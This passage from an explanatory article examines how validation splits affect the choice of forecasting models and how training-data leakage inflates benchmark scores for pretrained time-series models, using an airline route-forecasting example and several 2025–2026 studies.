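- **The score:** the result for each entity, a simple baseline on the same rows, and an interval with the unit behind it (routes or weeks, for example).

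They should also publish the lists of training and test entities, or coded names if the real ones are confidential.

The airline can report much of this in a few lines: "The test covers ten routes absent from training, with both directions combined, from 1 September 2025 to 31 August 2026 (3,650 rows). All training outcomes were known by 31 August 2025. The model received no sales history for these routes. We scored the test set once. The mean absolute error was 2.9 tickets a day, with a 95% interval of 2.2 to 3.6 based on ten route averages, which ranged from 1.9 to 5.3."

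## Does validating on unseen series choose better models?

An analyst can use validation scores to estimate how large a model's errors will be or to choose between models. A split that suits one purpose may be poor for the other. Suppose an airline compares three models using two splits. The table shows hypothetical errors, measured in tickets per day.

| Model | True error | Estimate from first split | Estimate from second split |
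|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.7 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| B | 2.8 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| C | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 |

The first split's error estimates are off by only 0.07 tickets on average, but they make model B look better. The second split's estimates are all 0.5 tickets too high, yet they rank the models correctly because the bias is the same for each. A split that matches the real forecast should give a better estimate of the error, but it won't necessarily lead to a better choice of model.

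### Choosing and scoring on separate data

The more candidates an analyst compares, the more the winner's validation score overstates its accuracy. According to *Falsifiable Compositional Reasoning in Time Series Forecasting* (2026), the winner's apparent error is too low by an amount on the order of

σ × √(2 ln M / T)

where M is the number of candidates, T is the effective number of independent validation windows, and σ is the spread of the error between windows. If σ is 2 tickets and T is 100, the bias is about 0.43 tickets with ten candidates and 0.74 with a thousand.

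An analyst can avoid this bias by repeating the split inside the training data, a method called *nested cross-validation*. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (2026) describes a study that used five outer and five inner folds to choose among many modelling pipelines. Baygin and colleagues note that nesting may add little if the analyst fixes the model in advance and has a large, untouched test set.

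Nesting can change which model looks best, even if the split already holds out whole entities. In *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning*, Del Pup, Zanola and colleagues (2025) trained over 100,000 neural networks on brain recordings. In one comparison, they held out one person at a time. Without nesting, they used that person's data both to decide when to stop training and to score the model. With nesting, they used a different person's data to decide when to stop.

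On a task of detecting Parkinson's disease in 81 people, a larger network, DeepConvNet, had the highest median accuracy without nesting, at 100%, while the smallest network, ShallowConvNet, had 99%. With nesting, DeepConvNet fell to about 82% and ShallowConvNet to 88%, which made ShallowConvNet the best of the four networks.

### What studies of single series found

Forecasters first studied these choices with local models, which are each fitted to a single series. A single series can be split only by time, so they compared ways of doing that.

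Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019) tested 11 ways of estimating a model's error on 62 real series in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*. They estimated the error from the first 70% of each series, then retrained the model on that part and measured its true error on the rest. The best method on average was repeated holdout, which picks several random dates and, for each one, trains on values before it and tests on values after it.

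The results depended on whether a series was *stationary*, meaning that its average, its variance and its correlation with its own past don't change over time. Ordinary cross-validation with shuffled rows had the best average rank on the 31 stationary series but was among the worst methods on the other 31. Cross-validation generally underestimated the error, while methods that kept the rows in date order generally overestimated it.

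*Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting* (Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares, 2021) looked at model choice instead, using ten validation methods to choose among 50 models on 3,111 series. The methods picked the best model only 7% to 10% of the time, compared with 2% for a random guess. However, the chosen model's error was typically only 0.28% to 0.58% above that of the best. With shuffled cross-validation the gap was 0.32%, almost as small as with the best methods. For series with fewer than 1,000 values, the typical gap was larger, at 1.2% to 2.3%.

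The question came up again with global models because an analyst who trains one model on many series can hold out some of the series as well as the latest dates. *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series* recounts that these models did surprisingly well even on unrelated series, although forecasters had long expected them to help only when the series were similar.

### The 2026 benchmark

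Cerqueira, Oliveira and Roque (2026), in *Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting*, tested whether validating on unseen series leads to better global models. They selected among ten neural network architectures, using 11 public datasets with 5,776 series in total. The datasets ranged in size from eight exchange rates to 1,428 monthly series from a forecasting competition.

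The experiment had four steps:

1. Set aside the end of every series as the test period. Its length is twice the forecast horizon, which ranges from four to 14 time steps.
2. Remove a random 30% of the series from the remaining data, so that they appear only in the test.
3. Tune each architecture and estimate its error, using seven different splits of the remaining data.
4. For each split, choose the architecture with the lowest estimated error, retrain it on all the remaining data and score it on the test.

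One of the seven was an ordinary time split. The other six were *series-wise*, meaning that each used an entity-and-time split for validation. In each fold, the model receives the past of the validation series as context, so the experiment covers new series that have a history, unlike a product on its launch day. The six series-wise methods were:

- **Single holdout:** a random 70% of the series train the model and 30% validate it.
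- **Repeated holdout:** the same, with five random draws.
- **Monte Carlo:** 50% of the series train the model, 20% validate it and 30% go unused, with five random draws.
- **Bootstrap:** the researchers draw as many series as the data contain, with repeats allowed, and validate on the series they didn't draw (about 37%).
- **Repeated bootstrap:** the same, with five random draws.
- **Five folds:** each fifth of the series serves once for validation.

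Tuning used two nested loops. The inner loop tried 20 random settings for each architecture, and the outer loop compared the tuned architectures. The inner loop always used a time split, even for the series-wise methods, so the benchmark tests whether validating on unseen series helps choose an architecture, but not whether it helps choose the architecture's settings.

Cerqueira and colleagues ran the experiment with three random seeds, which gives 33 choices per method. They used five measures:

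- **Estimation gap:** the average absolute difference between an architecture's estimated MASE and its MASE on the test.
- **Over-optimism:** the share of cases in which the estimated MASE was lower than the test MASE.
- **Right choices:** how often the method chose the architecture that did best on the test.
- **Regret:** how much higher the chosen architecture's test MASE was than that of the best architecture, on average.
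- **Final MASE:** the average test MASE of the chosen architectures.

They calculated MASE by dividing all errors in a dataset by a single naive error instead of the usual separate one for each series, so series with large values count for more.

### Results with new series in the test

The table gives the results with 30% of the series withheld until the test. Higher is better for right choices, and lower is better for the other measures.

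| Method | Estimation gap | Over-optimism | Right choices (of 33) | Regret | Final MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time split | 0.109 | 0.324 | 9 | 0.034 | 0.883 |
| Single holdout | 0.141 | 0.373 | 12 | 0.019 | 0.858 |
| Repeated holdout | 0.132 | 0.261 | 7 | 0.020 | 0.859 |
| Monte Carlo | 0.140 | 0.267 | 10 | 0.016 | 0.857 |
| Bootstrap | 0.120 | 0.315 | 8 | 0.023 | 0.864 |
| Repeated bootstrap | 0.126 | 0.255 | 5 | 0.019 | 0.863 |
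| Five folds | 0.124 | 0.258 | 8 | 0.044 | 0.877 |

The time split estimated the error best but led to the worst final MASE. Cerqueira and colleagues conclude that validating on unseen series favours models that transfer well to new series. They recommend it when forecast accuracy is the main goal, particularly the two holdout methods and Monte Carlo.

The evidence for this is weaker than it appears from the averages, because the 0.026 gap between the time split and Monte Carlo comes entirely from two datasets. On Weather, which has only 21 series, the time split's final MASE was 1.115 and Monte Carlo's was 0.928. On quarterly tourism data, they were 1.387 and 1.278. On the other nine datasets, the time split was slightly better on average, at 0.801 against 0.802.

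A 95% interval for the gap, treating the 11 datasets as the sample, runs from about −0.02 to 0.07. Even that is biased in Monte Carlo's favor, because Monte Carlo had the best result of six methods. Two extreme datasets could less easily explain the time split's average rank across the datasets, which was the worst at 4.9 out of seven, but the best method's average rank was only 3.5.

The three seeds provide less evidence than three separate experiments would. With two of the seeds, the time split produced the same final MASE, to three decimal places, on ten of the 11 datasets. With the third seed, the time split made the most correct choices and tied for the lowest regret.

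Results also varied among the six series-wise methods. Single holdout was over-optimistic more often than the time split, and using five folds led to higher regret. Only two of the six methods led to the right choice more often than the time split, and the better of those two was ahead by three cases out of 33.

Regret is harder to compare across methods because each method tuned its own candidates. Subtracting regret from final MASE gives the average error of the best candidate, which was 0.849 for the time split and 0.841 for Monte Carlo. About a third of Monte Carlo's advantage in final MASE therefore came from better-tuned candidates, and the rest from choosing better among them.

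Less over-optimism doesn't necessarily mean more accurate error estimates. The series-wise methods validate only on unseen series, while 70% of the test series are known. They also train on fewer series during validation than the final model does. Both differences tend to make the error estimates too high, so it is unsurprising that most of these methods underestimated the error less often.

### Results without new series

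Cerqueira and colleagues repeated the experiment with the past of every series available for training, so that the test contained only known series.

| Method | Estimation gap | Over-optimism | Right choices (of 33) | Regret | Final MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time split | 0.092 | 0.306 | 11 | 0.012 | 0.849 |
| Single holdout | 0.109 | 0.424 | 9 | 0.024 | 0.864 |
| Repeated holdout | 0.105 | 0.261 | 12 | 0.020 | 0.862 |
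| Monte Carlo | 0.127 | 0.252 | 9 | 0.020 | 0.859 |
| Bootstrap | 0.119 | 0.306 | 15 | 0.025 | 0.871 |
| Repeated bootstrap | 14.321 | 0.242 | 9 | 0.019 | 0.860 |
| Five folds | 0.108 | 0.255 | 9 | 0.022 | 0.861 |

Now the time split had the smallest estimation gap, the lowest regret and the best final MASE. This reversal fits the idea that validation should match the real forecasting task, but the differences are again small. Nearly two-thirds of the time split's lead over Monte Carlo comes from one dataset of 203 quarterly series, and a 95% interval for the lead runs from about −0.005 to 0.025.

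Bootstrap chose the best model most often but had the worst final MASE, because its wrong choices led to larger errors. An analyst should therefore give more weight to regret or final error than to how often a method finds the best model. The estimation gap of 14.321 for repeated bootstrap probably comes from one or a few failed training runs, since its other results are ordinary.

### What a separate score for new series would add

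In the first experiment, 30% of the test series were new and 70% were known. If validating on unseen series helps only with new series, the gap of 0.026 would mean an improvement of about 0.09 on those series. But the gap could be the same if the chosen models were 0.16 better on new series and 0.03 worse on known ones. We can't tell from the published averages which case is true, and the second would be worse for an airline that mostly forecasts existing routes.

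Scoring the known and withheld series separately would also test the explanation for the results. On Weather, withholding series raised the time split's final MASE from 0.941 to 1.115 but barely changed Monte Carlo's. If the time split had chosen a model that transfers badly, most of that increase should be on the withheld series. If MASE rose by a similar amount on the known series, the cause was probably something else, such as unstable training on the 14 remaining series.

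Separate scores can change the choice of model too. Suppose an airline compares two models by their mean absolute errors in tickets a day.

| Model | Known routes | New routes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| B | 2.8 | 3.9 |

Model A has the lower overall error if fewer than 20% of forecasts are for new routes, and model B does if more than 20% are. A single validation score combines the errors on new and existing routes in whatever proportion the split produces.

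### Evidence from other fields

Researchers in image classification have studied a similar problem for longer. They group images into *domains*, such as photographs, sketches and cartoons, and want a model that works on a domain it wasn't trained on.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ways of choosing models for use on new domains, in an experiment with 45,900 neural networks. With a standard training method, models chosen by accuracy on held-out images from familiar domains averaged 67.0% accuracy on the new domain, while those chosen by accuracy on whole held-out domains averaged 63.8%. Most of this difference came from one artificial dataset of coloured digits. On the other six, the averages were 69.5% and 68.7%.

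Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tested a rule that keeps the 16 of 64 configurations that do best on familiar domains, then picks the one with the highest and most even scores on held-out domains. Zaveri fixed the rule before testing it on two new datasets with 14 target domains. It raised accuracy by an average of 0.097 percentage points over using familiar domains alone (95% interval −0.685 to 0.960), doing better on five domains and worse on nine.

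Zaveri suggests several possible reasons. The available domains may not differ from each other in the way that the next one will differ from them. Holding out a domain also leaves less variety for training. With three domains, each validation model trains on two, while the final model trains on all three.

The second problem should be smaller for an airline with 1,000 routes, because 800 of them probably offer nearly as much variety as all 1,000. It may be serious for datasets like Weather. Validating on unseen series could therefore still help in forecasting, but these studies are a reason not to assume it does.

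### Choosing a validation split in practice

If the set of series is stable, an analyst should validate with a time split. A time split matches the forecasts she will make, and in the benchmark it gave the best estimates and the best final accuracy. It also takes one round of training instead of the five needed for five folds.

If new series keep arriving, a forecaster has good reason to hold out some series as well, because she needs to know how large the errors on new series will be. This may also help her choose a better model, but the benchmark gives only weak support for that. Validating on unseen series doesn't reliably prevent bad choices. In one run on the quarterly tourism data, the model chosen with five folds had a final MASE of 1.914, compared with 1.434 for the model chosen with the time split.

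As in the ten-route example, one training run can give her separate scores for known and new series. She can then weight each score by the share of forecasts she expects to make for that kind of series. If the best candidates are still too close to separate, she can pick the cheapest to run.

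## What counts as an unseen series for a pretrained forecasting model?

In the splits so far, the analyst chooses which series the model trains on, but the developer of a pretrained forecasting model has already made that choice. Amazon's Chronos, Google's TimesFM and Salesforce's Moirai were each trained once on a large collection of series. An airline can give such a model a route's past sales as context and get a forecast without doing any training itself. Developers call this *zero-shot* forecasting.

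The analyst therefore can't hold London–Rome out of the training data. She can only check whether the developer left it out, by comparing her test series with the developer's records. Those records vary in how much they disclose. *Chronos-2* (2025) names 23 real datasets and gives the number of series in each. Toto, a model from the software company Datadog, trained on over two trillion values. According to *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (2026), about 75% of them are private measurements from Datadog's platform, which outsiders can't inspect.

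Even complete records don't settle whether a series counts as unseen, because it can be new to a model in some ways and not in others. Suppose the airline tests a model on London–Rome sales for May 2026.

| Most revealing data in training | What is new in the test |
|---|---|
| London–Rome sales for May 2026 | Nothing: the model has trained on the answers |
| London–Rome sales up to April 2026 | The dates, as in a time split |
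| Other routes' sales for May 2026 | The route, as in an entity split |
| Other routes' sales up to April 2026 | The route and the dates |
| No airline sales at all | The route, the dates and the kind of data |

Meyer and colleagues use the term *direct leakage* for cases where a test dataset was also in the training data. *Indirect leakage* is a form of trend leakage, in which the training data include related series that cover the test dates.

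### Datasets that no model has trained on

Meyer and colleagues traced the data behind 22 pretrained models published up to January 2026. Of the 401 datasets they identified, only about 24 (6%) were absent from every model's training data. Comparing all 22 models on unseen data is therefore limited to those datasets. Comparing two models is easier because it requires only datasets that neither was trained on.

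Some developers have trained models on data that others kept for testing. Lag-Llama and Timer were trained on an Australian electricity dataset, Moirai was trained on the earlier part and tested on the later part, and Chronos and TimesFM were only tested on it. A ranking of all five on that dataset would compare models that had already seen the series with models that hadn't.

A dataset's name doesn't reliably identify its contents. The same electricity records are called "Electricity" in two public collections and "ECL" in a third. The public collections Monash and GluonTS each have a dataset of car rides from 2015 and cite the same source, but the Monash dataset contains Lyft trips and the GluonTS dataset contains Uber trips.

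Test data can look quite different from training data that came from the same source. For example, Chronos was trained on solar power data for all US states, at hourly and five-minute intervals. GIFT-Eval, a benchmark for pretrained models, uses only the Alabama data, at intervals from ten minutes to a week. The TiRex and Toto developers noticed the connection and left the data out of training as a precaution. Sundial's developers say they removed overlaps with GIFT-Eval but don't list them.

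Copies are even harder to find after series are mixed. Chronos trained largely on artificial series, each combining one, two or three real series with random weights. The three counts are equally likely (*Chronos*, 2024), so about a third of the artificial series are single real series on a new scale.

*Time Series as Language* (2026) describes a model trained on GIFT-Eval's training collection and selected parts of the Chronos data. Those parts include ten million of these artificial series, although the selection was meant to avoid any overlap with the test data. If the series were generated using the published recipe, about 240,000 of them are unmixed stretches of the US solar data, and some of those should come from Alabama.

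Researchers also disagree about whether the same series at another frequency counts as a copy. The developers of TiRex and TimesFM treat the two as practically independent. Meyer and colleagues count them as related, with good reason, since an airline's daily sales add up to its weekly sales.

### How much direct leakage has raised scores

Meyer and colleagues collected cases in which researchers had unknowingly tested models on data the models had been trained on. They report that leakage in one benchmark led to a mean squared error "47% - 184% lower" than that of the best models without it. An error can't fall by more than 100%, so they may mean that the other models' errors were 47% to 184% higher. If so, the models with leakage had errors 32% to 65% lower. On datasets without leakage, the best pretrained model was ahead by only 0.3% to 14%.

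In another case, researchers tested Chronos on Spanish energy data from its training collection. Its percentage error was 4.9, compared with 8.1 for the best model that wasn't pretrained. These cases don't show how well Chronos would have done without the leak.

GIFT-Eval came closer to isolating the effect of leakage. It trained a new version of Moirai on data that excluded its test sets, then compared it with the original, whose training data included 0.1% of the test data. In Meyer and colleagues' summary of the results, the original's mean absolute percentage error was lower by 8 percentage points on short forecasts, 15 on medium ones and 29 on long ones. The gap was 4 points for the smallest model and 34 for the largest.

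The table behind these averages lists the same six pairs of errors for two different datasets, which is probably a copying mistake. Without the second of those datasets, the gaps by forecast length would be 7, 11 and 23 points. The two versions were also trained on different collections, so leakage may not explain the whole difference.

### Related series from the same dates

To measure indirect leakage, Meyer and colleagues trained a small neural network and had it forecast the S&P 500, an American share index, during the crash of early 2020. The 484 training series did not include the S&P 500. They were mostly cash withdrawals and tourism figures, along with seven other share indices.

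They prepared two versions of the training data, one with the seven indices ending in December 2019, before the crash, and one with them running to December 2020. Both versions had about 205,850 values, and only about 1,600 of those in the second came from the crash year.

Each version was trained with ten random seeds. Up to 1 May 2020, the mean absolute error averaged 217 index points without the crash year and 190 with it. The error was lower with the crash year for eight of the ten seeds, and the average reduction across all ten was about 12%. After 1 May, the averages were almost identical, at 108.3 without the crash year and 108.7 with it.

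The 95% interval for the improvement across the ten seeds is about 2% to 23%. It covers only the randomness of training, because the experiment has one crash and one test series. One of the seven indices, the Dow Jones, is nearly a copy of the S&P 500. The network may also have learned what crashes generally look like, which it could have learned legitimately from an earlier crash. Training on the 2008 crash instead would help separate these explanations.

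Meyer and colleagues also cite an experiment on public transport in Madrid, in which a model forecast metro journeys without training on any metro data. Its mean absolute error was 439 when its training data, from buses, roads and trains, ended before the test period, and 248, or 43% lower, when they continued through it. Nearly all the training series were closely related to the metro, so this is near the worst case. A large training collection would weaken the effect.

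### Rain gauges inside and outside the training data

Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) measured direct leakage in released models without retraining them in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* Chronos was trained on daily rainfall from one group of American gauges but not from a second group in the same national network. If training on a gauge's record made that record easier to forecast, Chronos should do better on the first group than on the second.

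They took 300 stretches of data from each group, all from 2010 to 2014. Each stretch has 576 days. The first 512 are context and the last 64 are the forecast period. They compared the first group with the released training files value by value, and 299 of the 300 stretches matched exactly. For the second group, they could only check that no such dataset was listed.

The usual scores were uninformative here because about 73% of days were dry. Chronos's central forecast was nearly always zero, so its MASE matched that of a forecast of no rain to four decimal places. Yang and colleagues instead used Chronos's training loss, summed over the forecast period. For each day, Chronos assigns probabilities to the possible amounts of rain, and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual amount.

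The gauges in Chronos's training data were harder to forecast than the gauges outside it. For the version with 46 million parameters, the average loss was 134.65 on gauges outside the training data and 5.03 higher on gauges inside it. The other three sizes gave similar results.

That could still hide an advantage if those gauges have less predictable rain. Yang and colleagues measured difficulty without using any model:

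difficulty = average daily rain in the forecast period / average day-to-day change in the context

They then fitted a regression in which β is the difference in loss that remains at equal difficulty:

loss = α + β × (1 if the gauge was in training, otherwise 0) + γ × difficulty

For the 46-million-parameter version, β was 3.15, with a 95% interval from −6.46 to 12.89. A negative β would mean that training on the gauge had helped, so the largest advantage consistent with the data is 6.46, or 4.8% of the average loss. With an advantage that large, Chronos would assign about 10% more probability to the actual values on a typical day. The table shows how this upper limit depends on the method.

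| Method | Upper limit on the advantage |
|---|---|
| Regression, resampling gauges | 4.8% to 5.2% |
| Regression, resampling areas of 2° by 2° | 5.2% to 5.7% |
| Regression, three other measures of difficulty | 0.8% to 3.3% |
| Comparison with models that hadn't trained on the gauges | 5.8% |

Resampling whole areas gives a wider interval because neighbouring gauges record the same storms. The last method needs no measure of difficulty. Five versions of Moirai, TimesFM and Lag-Llama, none of which has these gauges in its listed training data, also forecast the first group less accurately, by a similar amount.

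The study could easily have missed a modest advantage, because it had an 80% chance of detecting one only if the advantage was at least 11.5% of the loss. The limit of about 5% is lower than 11.5% because the observed difference happened to be in the opposite direction.

The comparison also does not measure indirect leakage. A typical gauge in the second group was 39 km from one in the training data, so Chronos had trained on many of the same storms. The limit applies only to the additional effect of training on a gauge's own record.

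### How often a model must see a series

Yang and colleagues then continued training six released models on 9,890 stretches of rainfall data, about 19% of which were planted copies. Some were exact copies, some were near copies with a correlation of 0.99 to the original, and some were blends of the original with another series. Each model went through the data ten times, so the copies of a given original appeared between 10 and 320 times during training.

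All forecasts improved with training, so they compared the planted stretches with 400 others that the models never saw. They counted copies as detectable if at least four in a group of ten showed a larger improvement than 95% of the unseen stretches, or if the group's average improvement was clearly larger than that of the unseen stretches. The table gives the smallest number of exposures at which copies became detectable.

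| Model | Exact copies | Near copies | Blends |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM, both versions | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| Chronos, both sizes | 20 | Never | Never |
| Lag-Llama | 80 | Never | At 10 but not above |
| Moirai, small | Never | Never | Never |

When they repeated the experiment for two models and scored them after every pass through the data, the threshold fell to 8 for the large Chronos model and 9 for the smaller TimesFM model. The thresholds for exact copies therefore range from 8 to 80, with none detected in Moirai.

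This helps to explain the rain gauge result. Yang and colleagues estimate that each day of a gauge's record appeared unmixed in about 1.2 of the sequences Chronos trained on. The chance that any exact 576-day stretch appeared was about one in 551. Planted copies should also be easier to memorize than ordinary training data, because they make up a large share of the data and come last.

The estimate doesn't carry over to smaller datasets. Chronos picks a dataset at random before it picks a series, and each of its 28 real datasets has the same chance whatever its size. The rain gauge dataset has about 235 million values, while a popular hourly electricity dataset has 8.4 million and the hourly series of the M4 forecasting competition have about 0.37 million. The same arithmetic gives about 34 appearances for each electricity value and 770 for each M4 value. The values appear in overlapping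 sequences rather than exact copies, so these counts aren't directly comparable with the thresholds. Even so, leakage could matter much more for these datasets than for the rain gauges.

The Moirai results also conflict less than they seem to. The planting experiment used only the small version, because the large one couldn't be trained stably. The small version also gained little from leakage in GIFT-Eval's comparison, where the large version gained the most.

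### A test on data from 2026

Testing on newer data is a simpler way to exclude direct leakage. In *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) tested 13 forecasting methods on seven groups of series, with every forecast starting on 1 January 2026. Six were pretrained models, four were classical methods and three were models trained on each dataset.

The pretrained models did best on five of the seven groups: daily, weekly and monthly Wikipedia page views, hourly weather and hourly air quality. Theta, a classical statistical method, ranked first on Danish electricity, but its lead over the best pretrained models was not statistically significant. On exchange rates, no method was distinguishable from any other.

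*TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026) announced the model of that name on 31 August 2026, so Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi are wrong to say that every model came out before 2026. Its model card, Google Research's *TimesFM 3.0 (PyTorch)*, lists page views up to November 2023, Google search data up to the end of 2022, GIFT-Eval's training collection and artificial data. The test data were therefore probably new to the model, but this conclusion relies on the developer's account of the training data rather than the release date. Without TimesFM-3, the pretrained models would still win the same five groups.

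The largest gain was on weekly Wikipedia page views, where the best pretrained model's MASE was 28% lower than the best classical method's. Page views make up most of TimesFM's training data. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi infer that a model keeps an advantage in a familiar domain even when the test dates are new. They found that neither seasonality nor noise in the series explained the pattern of gains.

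They also compared two families of models on the same series, so differences in difficulty between series can't explain the result. When they ranked the six pretrained models on each series, the TimesFM models placed an average of 0.53 places ahead of the Chronos models on Wikipedia and only 0.09 places ahead elsewhere.

But Chronos was also trained on Wikipedia data. *Chronos* lists daily page views for 100,000 articles in its training data, and *Chronos-2* lists hourly, daily and weekly page views. The comparison is therefore between more and less exposure, with no unexposed baseline. The table gives the MASE on the three Wikipedia groups.

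| Method | Daily | Weekly | Monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best classical method | 0.928 | 1.499 | 0.746 |
| Best model trained on the dataset | 0.870 | 1.202 | 0.786 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 0.748 | 1.135 | 0.629 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.734 | 1.106 | 0.620 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 0.695 | 1.089 | 0.621 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.689 | 1.073 | 0.623 |

Most of the weekly gain is common to all the pretrained models. A neural network trained only on the test dataset's earlier values achieved about 70% of the gain, so pretraining wasn't needed for much of it. But in the daily and monthly groups, the pretrained models were well ahead of everything else.

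The monthly results are also evidence against the inference. TimesFM trained on monthly page views and the Chronos-2 list has none, so TimesFM should have its clearest advantage on monthly data, but the two models performed equally well there.

The p-value of less than 0.00001 overstates the strength of the evidence because the test assumes that the 2,254 series are independent. They all share one starting date, and only one of the five domains is Wikipedia. Familiarity could plausibly help, but this study can't separate its effect from other differences between the two families. A cleaner test would train one model twice, with and without page views, and compare both versions on later page views.

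Whether a model's familiarity with a series counts as leakage depends on the forecast. Someone forecasting page views in 2026 can use a model trained on earlier page views, since that data was already available. But a good score on page views would not be evidence that the model can forecast airline bookings.

### What each remedy prevents

Researchers have proposed four remedies, and each deals with a different part of the problem.

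| Remedy | Test data in training | Related series from the test dates | Familiar kind of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved datasets | Prevents it if the records are right | Doesn't prevent it | Doesn't prevent it |
| Data from after training | Prevents it | Prevents it | Doesn't prevent it |
| Held-out domains | Prevents it if the records are right | Reduces it | Prevents it if the records are right |
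| Disclosure of training data | Lets testers check | Lets testers check | Lets testers check |

**Reserved datasets** are the most common remedy. GIFT-Eval keeps 23 datasets for testing and offers developers a separate training collection of 230 billion values. But its test datasets also have a training part, which contains earlier values of the same series. *Moirai 2.0* (2025) reports that the model trained on 144,000 series from that part. Its GIFT-Eval score therefore comes from a time split, whereas a model trained only on the separate collection is tested on new series.

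According to its change log, the *GIFT-Eval* leaderboard has shown since August 2025 whether any test data were in a model's training data. It labels a model "zero-shot" only if the model was also not trained on the benchmark's training part. Readers still have to check which label a claim uses. IBM Research announced first places for two of its models among models without leakage, but specified that the comparison was among zero-shot models for only one of them.

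Another benchmark, fev-bench, reports leakage as a percentage for each model. *Chronos-2* lists 0% for Chronos-2, 1% for TiRex, 8% for TimesFM-2.5 and Toto, and 28% for Moirai 2.0. Developers have begun to adjust their training data to account for such benchmarks. For TimesFM-3, Google started from GIFT-Eval's training collection and removed the datasets that overlap with fev-bench. Jain and Sen report that TimesFM-3 ranks first among pretrained models on both benchmarks.

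Neither benchmark rules out indirect leakage, because their test dates are in the past and other training series cover the same dates. Meyer and colleagues give an example from an older public collection. Its test data include pedestrian counts in Melbourne in April 2020, and its training data include Melbourne's weather up to 2021. Several models trained on both datasets. Nobody has measured whether this helped them.

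**Data from after training** solve that problem. Meyer and colleagues propose letting developers train on any data, provided every test value is later than the latest training value of any model in the comparison. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues have since built TS-Arena, a live platform that collects models' forecasts before anyone knows the outcome.

The main drawback is that test data takes time to accumulate. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi had only eight complete months for their monthly forecasts. The test also has to be repeated on newer data, because new models can train on the old test data. Zhao, Xu and Xue (2026), in *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing*, make this objection and suggest altering the test series instead, for example by adding a sudden rise in demand or a failing sensor. A model can't have trained on the altered version, but it may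 still recognise the original, as TimesFM did with near copies and blends.

Later data can't be used to measure how much leakage raised an earlier score, because conditions change. Yang and colleagues found that rainfall from June 2024 onwards was easier to forecast than rainfall from 2010 to 2014 at the same gauges. This difference was about twice as large as the one they were trying to measure.

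**Held-out domains** would show how well a model does on an unfamiliar kind of data, but a tester can only choose them if the developer discloses which domains it used. The Chronos-2 list has taxis, bicycles and road traffic but no dataset of airline bookings, so bookings are probably a new domain for that model. Outsiders can't tell whether bookings are also new to Toto.

### Testing a pretrained model on an airline's own data

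An airline can find unseen series more easily than most researchers can. If it has never published or shared its bookings, they can't be in a developer's training data, so direct leakage is unlikely. The analyst should be more careful with public traffic statistics, which may be in that data.

Indirect leakage is possible even if a model never trained on the test series. Suppose an analyst tests a model on bookings from 2021, and the model trained on taxi rides and web searches from that year. It may have learned how travel recovered from the pandemic, which no forecaster knew at the start of 2021. She should therefore test only on dates after the latest training data of every model she compares. If a developer doesn't give that date, she can use the model's release date.

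She should also check that different models get different scores. On a route with few sales, a forecast of zero may score as well as any model, as it did with the rain gauges.

If the airline trains the model further on its own routes, the analyst controls that part of the training data and can hold out whole routes.
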